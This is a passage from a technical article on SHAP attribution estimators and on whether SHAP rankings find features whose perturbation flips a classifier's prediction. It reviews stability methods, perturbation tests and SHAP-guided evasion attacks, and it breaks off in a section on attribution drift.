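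The OddSHAP estimator samples coalitions in pairs and fits an ensemble of trees to predict the payoff from the list of known features. It uses the trees to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features, then includes those interactions in a regression like KernelSHAP's. With enough samples, it converges on the true Shapley values.

They compared 11 estimators on eight models, using 30 predictions from each. Two of the models were neural networks: DistilBERT, which judged whether film reviews were positive, and a vision transformer, which classified photographs. The others were tree ensembles. With about 100 evaluations per feature, the mean squared errors, in units of $10^{-5}$, included these:

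| Model | Features | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Trees, cancer data | 30 | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Trees, health survey | 79 | 350 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |

LeverageSHAP is a 2025 refinement of KernelSHAP that samples all coalition sizes equally often. RegressionMSR, also from 2025, fits trees to the payoff and then corrects for their errors. OddSHAP had the best average rank across the eight models, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on both networks. On the vision transformer, RegressionMSR reduced the typical error from about 0.011 with permutation sampling to about 0.003, which makes it easier to rank two image patches whose SHAP values are only 0.01 apart.

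Results for trees don't always carry over to networks. One method in the comparison assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. It was among the most accurate on several tree ensembles but did worse than permutation sampling on both networks, where large interactions matter more.

The amount of computation OddSHAP itself needs grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend limiting the number of interactions when the budget is large. With fewer than about ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP returns the estimates from the trees. *ShaplEIG* (2026) is designed for such small budgets and was tested with at most 512 evaluations. In *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, Aanes (2026) changed KernelSHAP so that it never draws the same coalition twice. This version performed only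 about as well as an existing improved KernelSHAP.

### Grouping pixels and tokens

Fumagalli and colleagues could measure errors on the networks because they had grouped the inputs. They divided each photograph into a 4-by-4 grid and treated each of the 16 patches as one feature, which leaves 65,536 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. The film reviews were excerpts of 14 tokens, with 16,384 coalitions. With so few groups and a single run per coalition, exact computation may be the simplest choice.

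Chen and colleagues recommend grouping similar neighbouring pixels into superpixels, or using phrases or sentences as the features of a text. A group's SHAP value need not equal the sum of its members' values. For example, if a network outputs 1 only when three features are all present, each feature gets a SHAP value of 1/3. If the analyst merges two of them, the pair gets 1/2 rather than 2/3, because the credit is now split equally between two features instead of three.

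Grouping can also hide a fragile feature. If one pixel in a patch raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount, the patch may get a value of zero. An analyst can start with large patches and split the highest-ranked ones, but should also split some low-ranked patches in case opposing effects have cancelled.

### Separating the sources of variation

Two SHAP rankings of the same features can differ for several reasons, and a useful check changes one thing at a time:

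| What changes | What stays fixed | What a different ranking suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders or coalitions | Network and background | The estimate needs more samples |
| Background rows from the same population | Network | The background sample is too small |
| Training data | Architecture and training method | The ranking depends on which examples the network saw |
| Starting weights and order of training | Data and architecture | Equally good networks use different features |

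Repeating a SHAP computation, such as KernelSHAP, with the same background rows won't reveal errors that come from the choice of rows. For example, if the background for a linear model is 100 random rows, the SHAP value of a feature with a slope of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of 0.3.

Changing the population changes the comparison, as in the example of the driver's crash risk, while drawing new rows from the same population does not. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) reports that physical activity mattered much more to a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death when he was compared with other older men instead of the general population. Averaging the rankings from the two populations would hide this real difference.

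An analyst looking for fragile features in a deployed network should keep the weights fixed, because a weakness in that network is real even if most retrained copies don't have it. Retraining is useful for checking whether the same features would probably matter in a replacement.

All of these checks keep the input fixed. Explanations can also change when the input is perturbed, which requires a separate test.

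### RoSHAP

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, propose a score for rankings that survive changes in the training data. They draw a bootstrap sample, which means picking examples at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original dataset. On average, about 63% of the original examples appear in it. They train a model on the sample, compute SHAP values for the examples left out, and add up each feature's absolute values to get a total $U_j$. After many repetitions, the score for feature $j$ is

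$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature scores well if its contributions are frequent, large and consistent. For example, if a feature's total is never zero, a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 give a score of 50, while a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 12 give a score of 12.

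The formula can also give consistency too much weight. A feature with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would score 100, twice as high as the feature with a median of 10. It therefore makes sense to report the median and standard deviation alongside the score.

In a simulation, Xiang and colleagues created 600 examples with 1,000 features, of which only 10 carried information about the class. They trained tree ensembles and compared RoSHAP with ordinary SHAP from a single split of the data:

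| Method | Informative features in the top 12 | Rank of the most informative feature | Lowest rank of an informative feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, one run | 5 | 669 | 670 |
| RoSHAP, 10 runs | 8 | 2 | 317 |
| RoSHAP, 1,000 runs | 8 | 1 | 85 |

In the single run, the most informative feature had a SHAP score of zero, so its rank among the other features that scored zero means little. The table shows only one ordinary run, though, and another might have done better. Ten runs were enough to stabilize the top of the ranking, and the other 990 mainly improved the positions of weak features.

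The rankings were also unstable on real data. The Golub dataset has measurements of 7,129 gene probes for 72 leukaemia patients. Tree ensembles classified the test patients perfectly on three different splits of the data, but the three highest-ranked genes changed each time. With so many genes and so few patients, different sets of genes can predict the disease equally well. On a dataset of 6,598 molecular shapes with 166 features, RoSHAP chose features about as well as the other methods, because many features were similarly important.

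Xiang and colleagues trained 50 vision transformers on bootstrap samples of CIFAR-10 and computed SHAP values for 576 patches of each image. Most of the networks correctly recognised one picture of a ship, but the patch with the largest SHAP value was on the water in one run and on the ship in another. After they combined the runs, most of the attribution was on the ship.

This example is striking, but it is weak evidence about networks in general because it covers only a couple of images. The RoSHAP paper leaves randomness in the model itself, as opposed to the data, to future work. Its tests measured how well models predicted with the selected features, not whether small changes to those features altered a prediction. For an engineer who has to protect one particular network, RoSHAP may even hide a weakness that few of the retrained models share.

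### Interval-valued SHAP

Retraining a model many times takes a lot of computation. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated retraining by working out which claims about importance would still hold under a stated amount of uncertainty. Their method applies to decision trees and random forests.

Each leaf of a decision tree predicts a probability from the training examples that reached it. If 20 of the 50 examples in a leaf belong to the class of interest, the leaf predicts 0.40. Zhu and colleagues imagine adding a few examples whose classes are unknown, while keeping the tree's branches the same. With two extra examples in this leaf, the probability could be from 20/52 to 22/52, or about 0.38 to 0.42.

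With the branches fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf probabilities:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\ell}a_{i\ell}\,w_\ell,$$

where $w_\ell$ is the probability at leaf $\ell$ and $a_{i\ell}$ does not depend on the leaf probabilities. This makes it easy to find the smallest and largest SHAP values that the extra examples could cause. The pessimistic version places the examples in whichever leaves would change the SHAP value most. A milder version averages over random placements.

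For one patient, a tree predicted no diabetes. With two extra examples, the sizes of the three largest SHAP values had these pessimistic intervals:

| Feature | SHAP value (size) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

The intervals for glucose and body mass index overlap, so it is uncertain which ranks first. Both are clearly above age, so the top two features are robust as a set.

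Comparing separate intervals for two features can be too cautious, because the extremes may require different leaf probabilities that cannot occur together. Zhu and colleagues point out that an interval for the difference $\phi_i-\phi_j$ is more accurate. If that interval excludes zero, the order of the two features is robust even if their separate intervals overlap.

They compared the interval widths with the variation in SHAP values across 100 retrained models. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. In random forests, the intervals were also wider when the prediction was less certain. This matters for fragility because predictions near the decision boundary are the easiest to flip.

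Part of the method could carry over to neural networks. If an engineer freezes every layer except the last, each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. SHAP values are additive, so a feature's SHAP value for the logit is a weighted sum of its SHAP values for those units. Ranges for the last layer's weights would then give intervals for the SHAP values. These ranges are hard to choose because a weight has no example count to base them on. Retraining only the last layer on bootstrap samples would be one way to get them with fairly little compute, but it would miss any uncertainty in the earlier layers.

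### A short protocol

For one trained network, the following check is usually enough:

1. Choose the payoff and the background population, and keep the weights fixed. Run the estimator at least ten times with new random seeds and a new sample of background rows each time.
2. Report each feature's average SHAP value with an interval. With ten runs, a 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.3 times the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$.
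3. Compare the highest-ranked features between runs. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the top $k$ features in two runs, their overlap is $|T_1\cap T_2|/k$. Average this over all pairs of runs.
4. Treat features with overlapping intervals as tied, unless an interval for their difference excludes zero. If a tie crosses the cutoff at $k$, keep all the tied features.

Two lists of 5 features picked at random from 20 overlap by 25% on average, so an overlap of 40% is poor. If two lists share four of their top five features, the overlap is 80%, and the intervals may show that the two features they don't share are tied.

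Chen and colleagues note that some estimators stop when the largest standard deviation falls below a threshold, even though features with similar SHAP values could still change places in the ranking. They suggest stopping only when more samples would be very unlikely to change the order. They also recommend reporting the type of SHAP value, the background data and the estimator, since a ranking is hard to reproduce without them.

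A ranking can pass all of these checks and still be useless for finding fragile features. With a fixed background, DeepSHAP's Rescale rule gives 5 and 0 for the max-pooling unit every time. Exact SHAP values can mislead just as consistently. In the earlier network with three binary features, the only feature that could change the output on its own gets a SHAP value of zero every time the analyst calculates it.

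## Testing the ranking by perturbing the features

The direct way to test whether a SHAP ranking identifies fragile features is to change the features and see whether the prediction changes. If features with high SHAP values are fragile, changing them should flip more predictions than changing other features by the same amount. Several published comparisons allowed one method larger changes or more attempts than another, so this section first describes a fair test.

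### A test with equal budgets

For a trained classifier, the test has five steps:

1. Fix the allowed change. Choose the scale, the largest change and each feature's valid range, so that a count stays a whole number and an age stays positive. Leave out features that nobody could change, and move features together if one fault would affect them all.
2. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value on one sample of inputs, and perturb them in a different sample.
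3. Make rival rankings from the first sample: one random, one by slope, and one exhaustive. For the exhaustive ranking, sweep each feature through its allowed values, one feature at a time, and count the flips.
4. Give every ranking the same test inputs, number of features, size of change and number of attempts.
5. Record the flip rate and the smallest change that flips each prediction.

The separate samples matter most for the exhaustive ranking. Its top feature is the one that flipped the most predictions, which is partly luck, so the flip rate measured on the same inputs will be too high. The random ranking needs many draws because a single draw might put the most fragile feature first.

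Ranking single features exhaustively often takes less computation than SHAP. With 60 features and 21 values each, it takes 1,260 runs of the network per input, while permutation sampling with 64 orders and 100 background rows takes about 384,000. However, DeepSHAP needs only about 200 passes, and the slope needs one forward and one backward pass. Exhaustive search takes far more runs when features change together. Trying every pair of those 60 features, with 21 values for each member, takes about 780,000 runs. For larger sets, an attack such as PGD, restricted to the chosen features, is therefore more practical.

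Some predictions will not flip within the budget. The analyst should count these as "above the budget" and report a median. For example, if the smallest perturbations that flip three of five predictions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the other two do not flip, the median is 0.4. Averaging only the three that flipped would give 0.23 and make the feature look more fragile than it is.

Using the same inputs for every ranking also makes small differences easier to detect, because the comparison then depends only on the inputs where two rankings disagree. Suppose perturbing the top SHAP feature flips 15 predictions that perturbing the feature with the steepest slope does not, and the reverse happens for 5 others. If the two features were equally good choices, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

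If the SHAP ranking beats the random ranking but not the slope ranking, it has identified features that matter, but the slope would have done as well with less computation. If it comes close to the exhaustive ranking, the engineer has some reason to trust it on similar inputs. If it does no better than random, the engineer should not use it to decide which features to protect.

### What deletion tests miss

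Many researchers test explanations by deletion instead. They replace the highest-ranked features with a fixed value, such as grey for a pixel, and measure how quickly the model's score falls. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that "deleting" a pixel that is already grey doesn't change it, so the test underrates that pixel. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) describe the same bias with black as the replacement in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*. Bright pixels then change the most, so an explanation that does well on the test may leave out a dark-coloured dog.

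Deletion also overlaps with SHAP. Deleting feature $i$ from the full input reduces the payoff by $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, which is one of the marginal contributions that SHAP averages, with a weight of $1/n$. If the test uses the same baseline as the SHAP values, it misses the same kinds of fragility.

For example, let $f=1-5p+q$, where $p$ and $q$ are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and suppose the model accepts anything above 0.5. At the input $p=0$, $q=0.2$, the output is 1.2. With a black baseline, the SHAP values are 0 for $p$ and 0.2 for $q$. Deleting $p$ changes nothing and deleting $q$ lowers the output to 1.0, so the deletion test agrees with the SHAP ranking. But brightening $p$ by 0.15 lowers the output to 0.45 and flips the decision, while no allowed value of $q$ can flip it.

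Hsieh and colleagues found this dependence on the baseline in trained networks. SHAP values with a baseline of zero did much better on deletion tests when the replacement value was close to zero than when it was 0.75, 1 or random. A good deletion score may therefore show only that the explanation and the test use similar replacements.

### Searching for the smallest flip

Hsieh and colleagues replaced deletion with small, deliberately chosen changes. For a set of features $S$, they measure

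$$d_S(x)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{class}(x+\delta)\neq\text{class}(x)\;\text{ and }\;\delta_i=0\text{ for }i\notin S.$$

This test measures the smallest change to a set of features, rather than to a single feature, that flips the prediction. If the top-ranked features are the fragile ones, a small change to them should be enough, while flipping the prediction by changing only the other features should take a large change.

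In a linear model, the distance has a simple formula. If the score is $s>0$ and the model rejects anyone below zero, then

$$d_S(x)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}w_i^2}}.$$

For a given number of features, choosing the steepest ones minimizes this distance. In the earlier loan model, $3x_{\text{income}}+x_{\text{tenure}}-2x_{\text{debt}}$, suppose every feature averages zero in the background data. An applicant with average income, tenure of 0.5 and debt of −0.2 then has a score of 0.9, with SHAP values of 0 for income, 0.5 for tenure and 0.4 for debt.

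| Ranking | Top two features | Smallest flip using those two | Smallest flip using the other one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Tenure, debt | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Slope | Income, debt | 0.25 | 0.90 |

An engineer who used the SHAP ranking to choose two features to protect would leave income exposed, and changing income by 0.30 would be enough to flip the decision. Protecting the two steepest features instead would raise the change needed to 0.90.

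Hsieh and colleagues ran the same comparison on networks trained on MNIST, ImageNet and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic. For each ranking, they gradually increased the number of top features being perturbed, plotted the size of the smallest perturbation PGD found that flipped the prediction, and calculated the area under the curve. The table lists these areas alongside those from a deletion test that used random replacement values. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

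| Test | Data | SHAP | Slope | Random | Greedy-AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest flip | MNIST | 101.5 | 91.7 | 193.8 | 82.8 |
| Smallest flip | ImageNet | 60.0 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 44.0 |
| Smallest flip | Text | 3.34 | 2.91 | 7.64 | 2.41 |
| Deletion | MNIST | 213.3 | 153.6 | 312.1 | 94.2 |
| Deletion | ImageNet | 143.3 | 276.8 | 314.8 | 219.5 |
| Deletion | Text | 2.23 | 2.57 | 2.63 | 1.56 |

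On all three datasets, ranking features by slope was better than SHAP at finding small changes that flip the prediction. On ImageNet, SHAP did slightly worse than a random ranking, although it had the best deletion score of any method tested. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that this deletion score came from artifacts, because the SHAP values for ImageNet looked noisy. Estimation error may explain part of SHAP's poor result, since the images have so many pixels.

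The smallest-flip test also favours the slope to some extent. Networks are often close to linear over short distances, and the formula above shows that ranking by slope is then nearly the best possible choice. PGD also follows the slope, and it can only show that a flip exists at a certain distance, so it may miss a shorter one. The comparison is still valid for someone worried about small joint perturbations, because the test measures what an attacker using them would exploit. However, the averages come from only 100 examples per dataset.

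The last column shows Greedy-AS, which Hsieh and colleagues designed for this test, so its good results are not surprising. Greedy-AS builds a set of features one at a time. Always adding the feature that shortens the distance most would miss pairs of features that matter only together, so Greedy-AS estimates how much each candidate helps, on average, when it is added along with a random selection of the remaining features. This average is a Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value but gives every coalition the same weight.

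On handwritten digits, most other explanations, including SHAP, highlighted the white strokes. Greedy-AS also highlighted black areas where an added stroke would change the digit, such as the upper left of a 7, where it would make the 7 look like a 9.

### Measuring fragility with proven bounds

A failed attack does not prove that a feature is safe, and Fel and colleagues report that Greedy-AS can need more than 50,000 attacks to explain one prediction. Their alternative, EVA, uses verification methods, which calculate bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every allowed perturbation.

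Let $c$ be the predicted class and $B$ the set of allowed perturbations. EVA starts from the best result an attacker could achieve:

$$AO(B)=\max_{\delta\in B,\;c'\neq c}\big[f_{c'}(x+\delta)-f_c(x+\delta)\big].$$

If this number is negative, no allowed perturbation can flip the prediction. Computing it exactly is impractical for most networks, so EVA uses a proven upper bound, $\overline{AO}(B)$. The importance of a group of features $u$ is the amount by which the bound falls when those features must stay fixed:

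$$\text{EVA}(u)=\overline{AO}(B)-\overline{AO}(B_u),$$

where $B_u$ contains only the perturbations that leave $u$ unchanged.

Suppose an attacker can move each feature of the loan applicant with a score of 0.9 by up to 0.2. The attacker's result is minus the lowest score they can reach. They can lower the score by $0.2\times(3+1+2)=1.2$, so the result is 0.3 and a flip is possible. Fixing income reduces the result to −0.3, and fixing debt reduces it to −0.1, so either one rules out every flip. Fixing tenure only reduces it to 0.1, so a flip is still possible. The EVA scores are 0.6 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0.2 for tenure, which are proportional to the slopes.

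Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other explanation methods, but not with SHAP. On MNIST, Greedy-AS scored best at finding small changes that flip the prediction and worst on deletion, which is further evidence that the two tests measure different things. EVA scored second best at finding small changes and best on deletion. It took 1.3 seconds to explain 500 images, compared with 335 seconds for Greedy-AS.

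EVA is less convincing for large networks because its proven bounds become too loose or too slow to compute. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues instead estimated the range of an internal layer from random samples, so the guarantee no longer held. They also allowed large perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, which on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 would let an attacker turn every pixel grey. An engineer interested in small faults would have to repeat the analysis with a smaller $\varepsilon$.

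### A network-traffic classifier

SHAP appeared to do much better in a computer security test. In *When Explanations Help Attackers*, Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues trained a neural network to classify network connections as harmless or malicious, using 60 features: six fields from each of the first ten packets. They ranked the features by running DeepSHAP on 100 malicious connections. Changing the top-ranked feature in 100 other malicious connections flipped 94 predictions from malicious to harmless. Changing randomly chosen features in the original 100 connections flipped 54.

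With 100 connections in each group, sampling error alone can't explain this gap. The 95% intervals are roughly 87% to 97% and 44% to 63%. The result on unseen connections also shows that the weakness was not specific to the connections used for the ranking. However, the two groups differed in more than how the features were chosen:

| | Guided by SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 100 unseen | The original 100 |
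| Features tried per connection | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |
| Values tried per feature | Many, up to the limit of the valid range | One |
| Flip rate | 94% | 54% |

The guided changes had a large advantage because the researchers searched through each feature's values until the prediction flipped. They tried only one new value for each randomly chosen feature, so a fragile feature could fail to flip the prediction because that value was a poor choice. Mangiacapre and colleagues don't report an overall flip rate for guided changes on the original 100 connections, which would have allowed a comparison on the same data.

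In another respect, the comparison understates SHAP's lead. All of the guided successes came from perturbing the top-ranked feature, and the second- and third-ranked features flipped none of the remaining six predictions. The random method could try up to three features. If its attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 54% success rate within three attempts corresponds to about 23% for each attempt. SHAP therefore probably chose a better feature than a random draw would have, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

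The SHAP ranking was not compared with slopes or with an exhaustive search. A simple look at the data might also have found the same feature. Its most common value in harmless traffic never occurred in malicious traffic, so it separated the classes well in this dataset.

The results for individual fields are less favourable to SHAP. Packet direction had 11% to 27% of the attribution, depending on the type of attack, but changing it at random never flipped a prediction. A packet can only travel in one of two directions, so a single change covers nearly every alternative value of this feature. The flags, which mark a packet's role in the connection, had at most about 6% of the attribution, yet randomly changing them in several packets flipped the prediction every time.

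Both mismatches could have the same causes as in the earlier small models. Direction may matter only when other fields are unknown, and the flags may be close to their background average. An engineer who protected the fields in SHAP order would still protect direction before flags.

Some of the flip rates for individual fields are uncertain because they come from few attempts. The researchers made at most three attempts per connection and stopped after the first success, so there were between 192 and 300 attempts across 60 features, or an average of three to five per feature. A flip rate of 100% could mean three successes out of three. The 0% flip rate for packet direction is more certain, since it covers ten features and probably 30 to 50 attempts.

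The top-ranked feature may not be fragile in the sense used here. It had to change by a large amount before the prediction flipped, and Mangiacapre and colleagues concluded that the network was fairly robust to small changes in it. An attacker may not care how large the change is, as long as the traffic still works. But an engineer concerned about small errors in the data learns little from a flip rate of 94% under large changes. For each of the 60 features, the distribution of the smallest changes that flip the prediction would be more useful.

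### Attacks that use SHAP values

Researchers have also built attacks around SHAP values for images. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, change only pixels that have large SHAP values and are close to black or white. They move each of these pixels towards the middle of the brightness range, in proportion to the size of its SHAP value. They compared this attack with a version of FGSM that takes several small steps:

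| Images | Misclassified, SHAP attack | Misclassified, FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 73% | 52% |
| Cats and dogs | 89% | 98% |
| MNIST | 60% | 34% |
| Men's and women's faces | 98% | 69% |

The SHAP attack did better on three of the four datasets. But Mollard and colleagues matched the strength of the two attacks by eye, adjusting each until the changes were barely visible or, for MNIST, about equally visible. We can't tell whether the match was fair by comparing the attacks' $\varepsilon$ values, because they are on different scales. FGSM's $\varepsilon$ is a change in brightness, while the SHAP attack multiplies its $\varepsilon$ by each pixel's SHAP value.

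The two attacks also spread their changes differently. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the SHAP values. At the suggested starting settings, the SHAP attack ignores pixels with SHAP values smaller than $2\sigma$. It changes a pixel at $2\sigma$ by 0.1 and a pixel at $10\sigma$ by 0.5. FGSM with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 can change every pixel, but none by more than 0.2. The SHAP attack therefore changes fewer pixels, but its largest change may be bigger. Reporting the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ sizes of both perturbations would make the comparison clearer.

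FGSM was also unusually weak on MNIST. Several steps totalling 0.2 fooled this network on only 34% of digits, although Goodfellow and colleagues fooled their networks on most digits with a single, slightly larger step. Mollard and colleagues attribute this to uninformative gradients, which can occur when a network is so confident that its loss is nearly flat. An attack on the logits would often avoid that problem and would be a stronger baseline.

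Even if the SHAP attack outperformed FGSM in a fair comparison, that would not show that SHAP had found the fragile pixels. The attack chooses pixels and then changes them by a rule, and either step could explain its success. A better control would apply the same rule to randomly chosen pixels of similar brightness, after shuffling the SHAP values among them. If the misclassification rate stayed the same, the ranking would have contributed nothing to the attack's success.

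*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on tabular data that uses SHAP values to decide which features to change and by how much. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against eight models on five datasets. This study also lacks a comparison with a random or slope-based ranking, so the result shows that the models were easy to fool but doesn't show that SHAP helped.

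### When groups of inputs go missing

Inputs can also fail without an attacker. A laboratory result may arrive late, or an applicant may leave part of a form blank. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) proposes a way to find confident predictions that such failures would change.

They group the columns of a table by the original field they came from. For each prediction, they measure how much the margin falls when they replace one group with its training average. They then replace the groups cumulatively, starting with the one that had the largest effect. The resulting certificate records the path and three measurements:

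- $k$ is the number of groups replaced when the prediction first flips.
- $A$ is the average share of the original margin lost along the path.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest partial degradation that flips the prediction, where 1 means complete degradation.

With one type of degradation, these combine into a fragility score:

$$1-e^{-u},\qquad u=\frac{1}{3}\left(A+\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right).$$

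For example, if a prediction flips after two groups are perturbed, loses half its margin on average and flips at a degradation of 0.5, then $u=1$ and the score is about 0.63. The certificate only records what happened under one chosen set of failures, so it does not prove robustness, despite its name.

Cenacchi and colleagues tested the score on seven tabular datasets with linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks. They considered predictions with at least 90% confidence and called one brittle if random masking, dropout or noise flipped it or removed at least half its margin. They didn't use these particular failures to compute the score. In a second test, they removed fields that were marked as missing or unavailable in the original data. The table gives each score's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

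| Score | Random failures | Realistic missing fields |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.448 | 0.481 |
| Largest drop from one group | 0.662 | 0.661 |
| Grouped SHAP | 0.718 | 0.696 |
| Average margin loss, $A$ | 0.756 | 0.748 |
| Full fragility score | 0.914 | 0.827 |

Grouped SHAP did better than confidence and slightly better than removing one group at a time. Its score was based on the share of total attribution from the few most influential groups. A high share is a sensible warning sign because a prediction that relies on one field may fail when that field is missing. The full fragility score did much better, but it had the advantage of running the model on damaged inputs that resembled the failures in the test.

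The comparison tests how well grouped SHAP identifies brittle predictions. Grouped SHAP could do badly at this and still rank the groups perfectly within each prediction. To test that ranking, an analyst could remove groups in SHAP order and count how many it takes to flip the prediction, then repeat this with the certificate's order. Where exhaustive search was feasible, Cenacchi and colleagues found that the certificate's order flipped the prediction with the smallest possible number of groups in about 87% of 2,048 cases, so it would be a demanding benchmark.

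### Features that become fragile in another context

Changing one feature at a time can miss a weakness that appears only after something else changes. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) looks for such weaknesses by comparing two inputs that differ in one feature. The method starts both inputs from the same uninformative state and reveals their actual values step by step. If the model's outputs differ along the way but are nearly equal at the end, the method counts the earlier differences as "fragility". This is narrower than the usual meaning because it covers only features that have almost no effect on the output once the input is complete.

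One experiment trained 135 classifiers on forest-cover data with two artificial features added: a context feature and a candidate feature whose effect could depend on the context. It tested whether an explanation could identify models in which the candidate seemed harmless in one context but changed predictions in another. The DECAF fragility score had a rank correlation of 0.974 with the rate of such changes on held-out data, compared with 0.481 for SHAP.

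SHAP picks up part of this effect because it averages over coalitions in which other features have different values. But its single number can't distinguish a feature that matters now from one that would matter in another context. SHAP did even worse when the candidate's effect reversed between contexts: its correlation with the rate of reversals was −0.205, compared with 0.987 for the DECAF component designed to detect them. The training tasks were designed to encourage these effects, so they were probably easier to detect than in an ordinary dataset.

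Some features flip the prediction only when other features take certain values. To look for them, an analyst can change one feature and, if the prediction doesn't flip, set a few other features to different realistic values and repeat the change. A feature found this way still deserves attention if that combination of other values is likely to occur.

### Words and prompts

Text is harder to perturb because words have no obvious scale. The text classifier that Hsieh and colleagues tested represents words as lists of numbers, and a small change to those numbers need not produce another real word. When they changed the numbers, the words SHAP picked needed much smaller changes to flip the predicted topic than random words did, and the words the slope picked needed even smaller ones. In the deletion test, however, SHAP did better than the slope. The best ranking for deleting words may therefore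 differ from the best ranking for altering them slightly.

For a language model, an analyst can treat each word or phrase of the prompt as a player. One possible payoff is the probability of the model's original answer when the prompt contains only the phrases in $S$, minus its probability when all the phrases are missing. With ten phrases, the analyst can feasibly compute exact Shapley values. These values measure the effect of including or removing phrases, not rewording them, so rewording a phrase with a value near zero could still change the answer.

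Deleting a phrase with a high value may not change the answer either. Suppose a prompt asks for a dinner suggestion and mentions in two places that the guest is vegetarian. The model suggests a lentil curry with probability 0.9 if at least one mention is present and 0.3 if both are missing. Each mention gets a Shapley value of 0.3, and together they account for the full difference of 0.6. Deleting one of them leaves the probability at 0.9, so an analyst has to delete both to see a change.

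Deletion can change the answer without exposing a weakness. If someone removes "vegetarian" from both places, a beef stew becomes a reasonable suggestion. Rewording is a better test of fragility if the new phrase means the same thing. A person should check at least a sample of the rewordings, because even a small change can alter the meaning.

The equal-budget test then works much as it does for numerical features. The analyst rewords the phrase with the highest Shapley value in several ways, does the same for randomly chosen phrases of similar length, and compares how often the answer changes. Many language models generate words partly at random, so the analyst also needs to run the original prompt repeatedly. If the answer changes in 8% of those repeats, in 20% of runs after rewording the top phrase, and in 18% after rewording a random phrase, the model is sensitive to wording in general,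 and the top-ranked phrase is hardly more fragile than the others.

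## Comparing SHAP values before and after an attack

The tests so far checked whether a perturbation changed the prediction. Another approach is to compute an input's SHAP values, attack the input, and compute them again. Some researchers treat the features whose SHAP values change most as weak points. For feature $i$, the usual measure is attribution drift:

$$D_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)|\,\big],$$

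where $x'$ is the attacked copy of $x$ and the average runs over the tested inputs.

### Three causes of drift

For example, a model might accept an input when its score $f=2a+bc-2.8$ is above zero. The input $a=b=c=1$ has a score of 0.2. With a baseline of all zeros, the SHAP values are 2 for $a$ and 0.5 each for $b$ and $c$, which split the credit for their product. If an attacker lowers $c$ to 0.6, the score falls to −0.2 and the model rejects the input.

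| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change made by the attacker | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| SHAP value before | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value after, explaining "accept" | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drift | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| SHAP value after, explaining the predicted class | −2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Drift | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The SHAP value of feature $c$ drifts because the attacker changed $c$. The SHAP value of feature $b$ drifts just as much, even though the attacker didn't change $b$, because $b$'s contribution depends on $c$.

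The drift of $a$ depends on which output the analyst explains. If the analyst explains the score for "accept" both before and after the attack, $a$ doesn't drift. But if the analyst explains whichever class the model predicts, the explanation after the attack is for "reject", whose score is $-f$, so every SHAP value changes sign. Feature $a$ then has five times the drift of the only feature the attacker changed. When the predicted class flips, a feature's drift is roughly twice the size of its original SHAP value, so the drift ranking mostly repeats the SHAP ranking.

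An analyst should explain the same output before and after the attack. It helps to report drift in the SHAP values separately for inputs that changed class and inputs that didn't. If the SHAP estimator is random, some drift will appear even without an attack, so the analyst should compare the drift after the attack with the drift between two runs on the original inputs, without subtracting one from the other.

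### Why drift does not measure sensitivity

Unlike sensitivity, drift measures a change in a feature's credit, not in the output, and the attack may have moved any number of features at once. By efficiency, the changes in credit add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_i\big(\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)\big)=f(x')-f(x).$$

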